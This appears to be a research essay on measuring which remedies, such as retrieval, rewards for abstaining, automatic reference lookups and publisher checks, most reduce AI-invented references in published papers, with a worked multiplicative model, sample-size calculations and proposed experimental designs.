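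Nobody keeps a registry of everything people have said or written. When a model works from a known document, software can search it for the exact words of a quotation. This catches an altered quotation but not one taken out of context. A summary is harder to check because a good one uses new wording, so the software has to assess whether the source supports it. Even the full text of a source may not settle a causal claim, such as that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, because studies disagree. A lookup can confirm only that the cited studies exist.

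## How to find out which intervention prevents the most published errors

Researchers have mostly tested interventions by counting the errors in a model's answers. But an invented reference is published only if somebody puts it in a manuscript and an editor lets it through. An intervention that halves the errors in answers may therefore prevent more or less than half of published errors.

### Published errors as a product

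The number of published inventions equals the number of requests multiplied by a series of shares, each of which applies only to the cases left from the previous step. The figures in this example are made up, but the last share is close to the 85.3% of invented references that survived from preprint to journal in the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

| Step | Share | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requests a reference | – | 1,000,000 |
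| The model lacks the fact | 0.30 | 300,000 |
| The model answers anyway | 0.60 | 180,000 |
| Retrieval does not correct the answer | 0.50 | 90,000 |
| The user does not catch the error | 0.40 | 36,000 |
| The editor does not catch the error | 0.85 | 30,600 |

Halving any one of the shares halves the total, to 15,300. The choice between remedies therefore depends on how far each share can realistically fall, how many requests the remedy reaches, what it costs and what else it changes. An automatic lookup might halve the share that editors miss, which would mean catching 57.5% of the inventions they receive instead of 15%. Halving the share that users miss would mean catching 80% instead of 60%, and a great many people would have to change their habits.

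A weaker intervention can prevent more published errors than a stronger one if it covers more cases. Suppose a check catches 90% of the inventions it examines, but the journals that adopt it handle only 30% of manuscripts. It prevents 27% of published inventions. A new product default that reaches 80% of requests and prevents 40% of the guesses in them would prevent 32%.

The number of requests also changes. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were still increasing when their data ended, although search and reasoning models had spread by then. Those improvements could still have helped. If retrieval halved the share of requests that lead to a published invention while requests tripled, published inventions would still rise by half. Researchers most likely to cite invented works are also writing more. From the years before 2023 to 2025, their output grew by a factor of 1.93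 on arXiv and 3.13 on SSRN, compared with similar researchers.

The product covers only errors that start with a missing fact, so it leaves out most misattributions. It also leaves out the correct answers that a remedy suppresses. An experiment would have to measure these separately.

### Whether people check less as systems improve

Changing one share can change another. Suppose new training halves the share of guesses, from 0.60 to 0.30. If users then see fewer errors and check less carefully, the share they miss might rise from 0.40 to 0.60. The total would be 22,950 instead of 15,300, so the training would prevent a quarter of the errors instead of half. If the share users miss rose to 0.80, the training would prevent none.

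An experiment on hiring suggests that this could happen. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. The recruiters were randomly assigned to receive no AI advice, perfect advice, or advice that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their system was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgements.

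Both imperfect systems improved the recruiters' decisions on average. But recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application, followed the advice more often and did worse than those with the 75% system. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that factored in the recruiters' confidence, but not on a count of right and wrong decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

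Dell'Acqua also gives a theoretical explanation, in which people check only when the risk of error outweighs the effort. For example, a user might consider the effort of checking as bad as a 10% risk of being wrong. If checking always finds the truth, this user will check a system that is wrong 20% of the time and end up with no errors, but won't check one that is wrong 5% of the time, so all of its errors will remain.

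A larger experiment also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but seeing its estimates still made them more accurate overall. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct judgement. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. In a second stage with new participants, seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

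Dell'Acqua's experiment gave people systems of different overall quality, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. Agarwal and colleagues varied how sure one system was about each statement. They also told participants the right answer every time, whereas an author who pastes in a fake reference may not find out for months, if ever.

Discovering a fake reference can prompt people to check, so a model that invents fewer references gives its users fewer reminders to do so. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Participants generally checked less when in a hurry or when little was at stake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did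 worse.

The way a product presents its answers may limit the problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people who checked facts in cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Other kinds of help, such as showing the AI's verdict, made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that both source passages and AI explanations sped up checking. With explanations, however, people relied more on the AI's answer when it was a list or a summary, so explanations may also increase reliance on AI-generated bibliographies.

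### How large an experiment has to be

Published inventions are rare in most fields, so an experiment needs many papers to detect a change. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If the remedy has the expected effect, the experiment will detect it four times in five, and if the remedy does nothing, the experiment will wrongly report an effect one time in twenty. To compare a rate *p*₁ with a rate *p*₂, each group needs roughly

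*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Change in the share of items with an invented reference | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 4% | 6,700 |
| From 1 in 277 to half that | 13,000 |
| From 1 in 277 to a fifth less | 98,000 |
| From 3.7% to half that | 1,200 |

The *Lancet* audit found the rate of 1 in 277 for biomedical papers in early 2026, and Sakai's team found the rate of 3.7% at the EMNLP conference in 2025. An experiment at a conference like EMNLP would need less than a tenth as many papers as one in biomedical journals, but the result might not apply to medicine.

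These figures hold only if the items are independent, but one careless user can produce many errors. If each user makes ten requests and the correlation between a user's results is 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large. The experiment that needed 6,700 requests per group would need about 12,700.

### Changing only the reward in training

A developer could train several copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the penalty for a wrong answer, and then ask each copy for references. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from the reward. Naboulsi considers such an experiment necessary to prove that rewards cause invented references.

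*TruthRL* comes closest, as it compared training with and without a separate reward for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes another project, Reinforced Hesitation, which trained separate models with different penalties. The same paper cautions that the penalty sets the threshold for answering only in theory, because a trained model may generalise poorly or misjudge its own uncertainty.

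The experiment has to count right answers as well as wrong ones. In the pilot study for *KARL*, rewarding only correct answers made a model more accurate, even on unfamiliar tasks, but stopped it from abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead tested giving an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

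The developer needs several training runs for each reward, because two runs with identical rewards can produce somewhat different models. With only one model per reward, even thousands of questions would not separate the effect of the reward from chance differences between runs. Repeating the training is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one. The experiment also stops at the model's answer, so it estimates only one share in the product.

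### Crossing search, abstention and lookup

Search, permission to abstain and an automatic reference lookup can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Researchers could divide 13,400 requests equally among the eight, or about 1,700 each. Each remedy would then be on for about 6,700 requests and off for about 6,700.

Testing the remedies together shows whether their effects overlap. Suppose search alone leaves 50% of the inventions and a lookup alone leaves 10%. If they work independently, the two together will leave 5%. If search removes only inventions that the lookup would also have caught, they will leave 10%, the same as the lookup alone. The remedies for invented package names did overlap, since combining all three was only slightly better than fine-tuning alone. Detecting an overlap takes roughly 54,000 requests, about four times as many as detecting a single remedy's effect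 of the same size.

The link-checking trial by Rao and colleagues comes closest to testing the lookup, and Naboulsi's prompts come closest to testing permission to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines abstention with search by training a search agent with a reward for declining to answer. The reward is larger for questions the agent rarely got right beforehand.

An experiment would need to treat the models more uniformly than Rao and colleagues could. Claude and GPT-5.1 checked links while they were writing, but Gemini checked its links in a separate step because Google's interface did not allow search and an added tool at the same time. The requests should also cover many fields, because error rates can differ between them. Before the check, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in health and medicine. Even a well-balanced experiment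 would provide no evidence about users, because the researchers would write the requests and nobody would publish the answers.

### Randomising a default and following the text

To include users, a company could turn on a reference lookup by default for a random half of them. Researchers would then count the invented references in the submitted documents that some users agreed to share. This would measure the combined effect on the model, retrieval and users, including any drop in their own checking. The count would come closest to the number of errors that reach an editor.

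Such an experiment should compare everyone who was given the lookup with everyone who was not, including those who turned it off, because they probably differ from the people who keep it on. If half the people given the lookup turn it off, a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4% shrinks to a drop from 5% to about 4.5%, and the experiment needs about 28,000 documents per group instead of 6,700.

The main weakness is that researchers can lose track of the text when users copy answers into other programs, rewrite them and send drafts to co-authors. Users who agree to share a manuscript may also be unusually careful, and knowing that somebody will examine the final version could make both groups check more.

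Researchers could run a smaller version in a laboratory. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which researchers planted hallucinated content in a writing task with an AI assistant, then recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected it. Such an experiment shows what people do with a false statement in front of them, but not what happens over weeks of revision.

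### Tracing published errors to their source

Researchers could also start from the published errors and work backwards. They would take papers with invented references and similar papers without any, and find out which tool, version and settings the authors had used. Without the second group, they couldn't tell whether a chatbot that produced 60% of the invented references was unreliable or just had 60% of the users.

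Zhao and colleagues made part of this comparison by matching affected papers with others from the same month and field. But signs of AI writing in an abstract do not show which model was used. Asking the authors may not reveal it either, because they may have forgotten, or a co-author may have added the reference, and few people want to admit to doing so.

An invented title is unlikely to occur anywhere else, so it could be used to find the AI conversation that produced it. A publisher could send the title to the main AI companies, which would search their records for it and report only the model version and whether web search was on. This would fail if the company had deleted the conversation, and the result would be misleading if the author had copied the reference from another paper. It would also require strict privacy rules, since searching the records could reveal who had asked for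 the reference.

Only the developers hold most of the records needed for this work, including the wording of requests, the model version, the settings, the pages that a search returned and how often models decline to answer in ordinary use. For commercial models, they also hold the earlier versions and the details of the rewards. Without OpenAI's retrieval data, for example, Rao and colleagues could not confirm why some of its models gave links that had apparently never existed. Publishers have the submitted and revised manuscripts, so neither side can measure the whole product alone.

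### Launch dates as natural experiments

When a company launches a feature on a known date, researchers can compare published errors before and after the launch without needing users' cooperation. This could test Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that AI search contributed to the rise from mid-2024.

A simple comparison of dates would be weak evidence, though. Agarwal and colleagues note that web search for GPT-4o rolled out gradually during 2024, so not everybody got it on the same day. Models also improved and the number of users grew over the same period, and papers appeared months after they were written.

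If developers release a feature gradually and share the list of who got it first, researchers could compare errors in papers from countries or universities with early access and from those still waiting. They could use preprints to get results sooner.

Publishers' own launch dates for reference checks are easier to use. A publisher that introduces the checks in some of its journals can compare published errors in those journals with errors in the rest, before and after the launch. If it chooses the journals at random, the comparison becomes a proper experiment on the share of errors that editors' checks prevent.

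### Acting on models, products or publishing

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how they score models. The argument for starting there is that a better model improves every product built on it. It can also reduce false claims that a database search can't catch, such as a wrong account of what a study found. But the developer has to give up some right answers, and how many published errors this prevents depends on how users respond.

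Rao and colleagues favour checking links before the user sees the answer. Their tool is only 83 lines of code, and the companies already run the products that would use it. But a lookup works only for things that exist in a register or at an address, and a weak model may fail to use the result. Users might also take a "verified" mark to mean that the source supports the claim, and stop reading the source.

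Topaz's team want publishers to check references before peer review. This catches invented references from any tool or paper mill. Zhao and colleagues also expect automated checks to help if publishers adopt them, but point out that nothing like a citation index exists for checking the factual claims in government reports and clinical notes.

False alarms are the main drawback for publishers. Even the tool that raised the fewest in the test by Badalova and Mayr would produce about 11 in a paper with 40 sound references. If 1 paper in 277 is affected, that means over 3,000 false alarms for each affected paper, though the true share of affected papers is probably higher.

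Journals could reduce this burden by sending flagged references back to the authors, who should have the works to hand. That might also improve checking. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) cites a 2000 experiment in which people checked an automated aid more, and made fewer errors, when they were accountable for accuracy.

A reference lookup built into the AI product seems the best candidate for the first large trial on invented references, because it costs little and removed most of the bad links in Rao and colleagues' experiment. A publisher's check would still catch invented references from products without a lookup. If each check halved the invented references that reached it, 7,650 of the 30,600 in the example would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because both checks would search many of the same databases and miss the same fakes.
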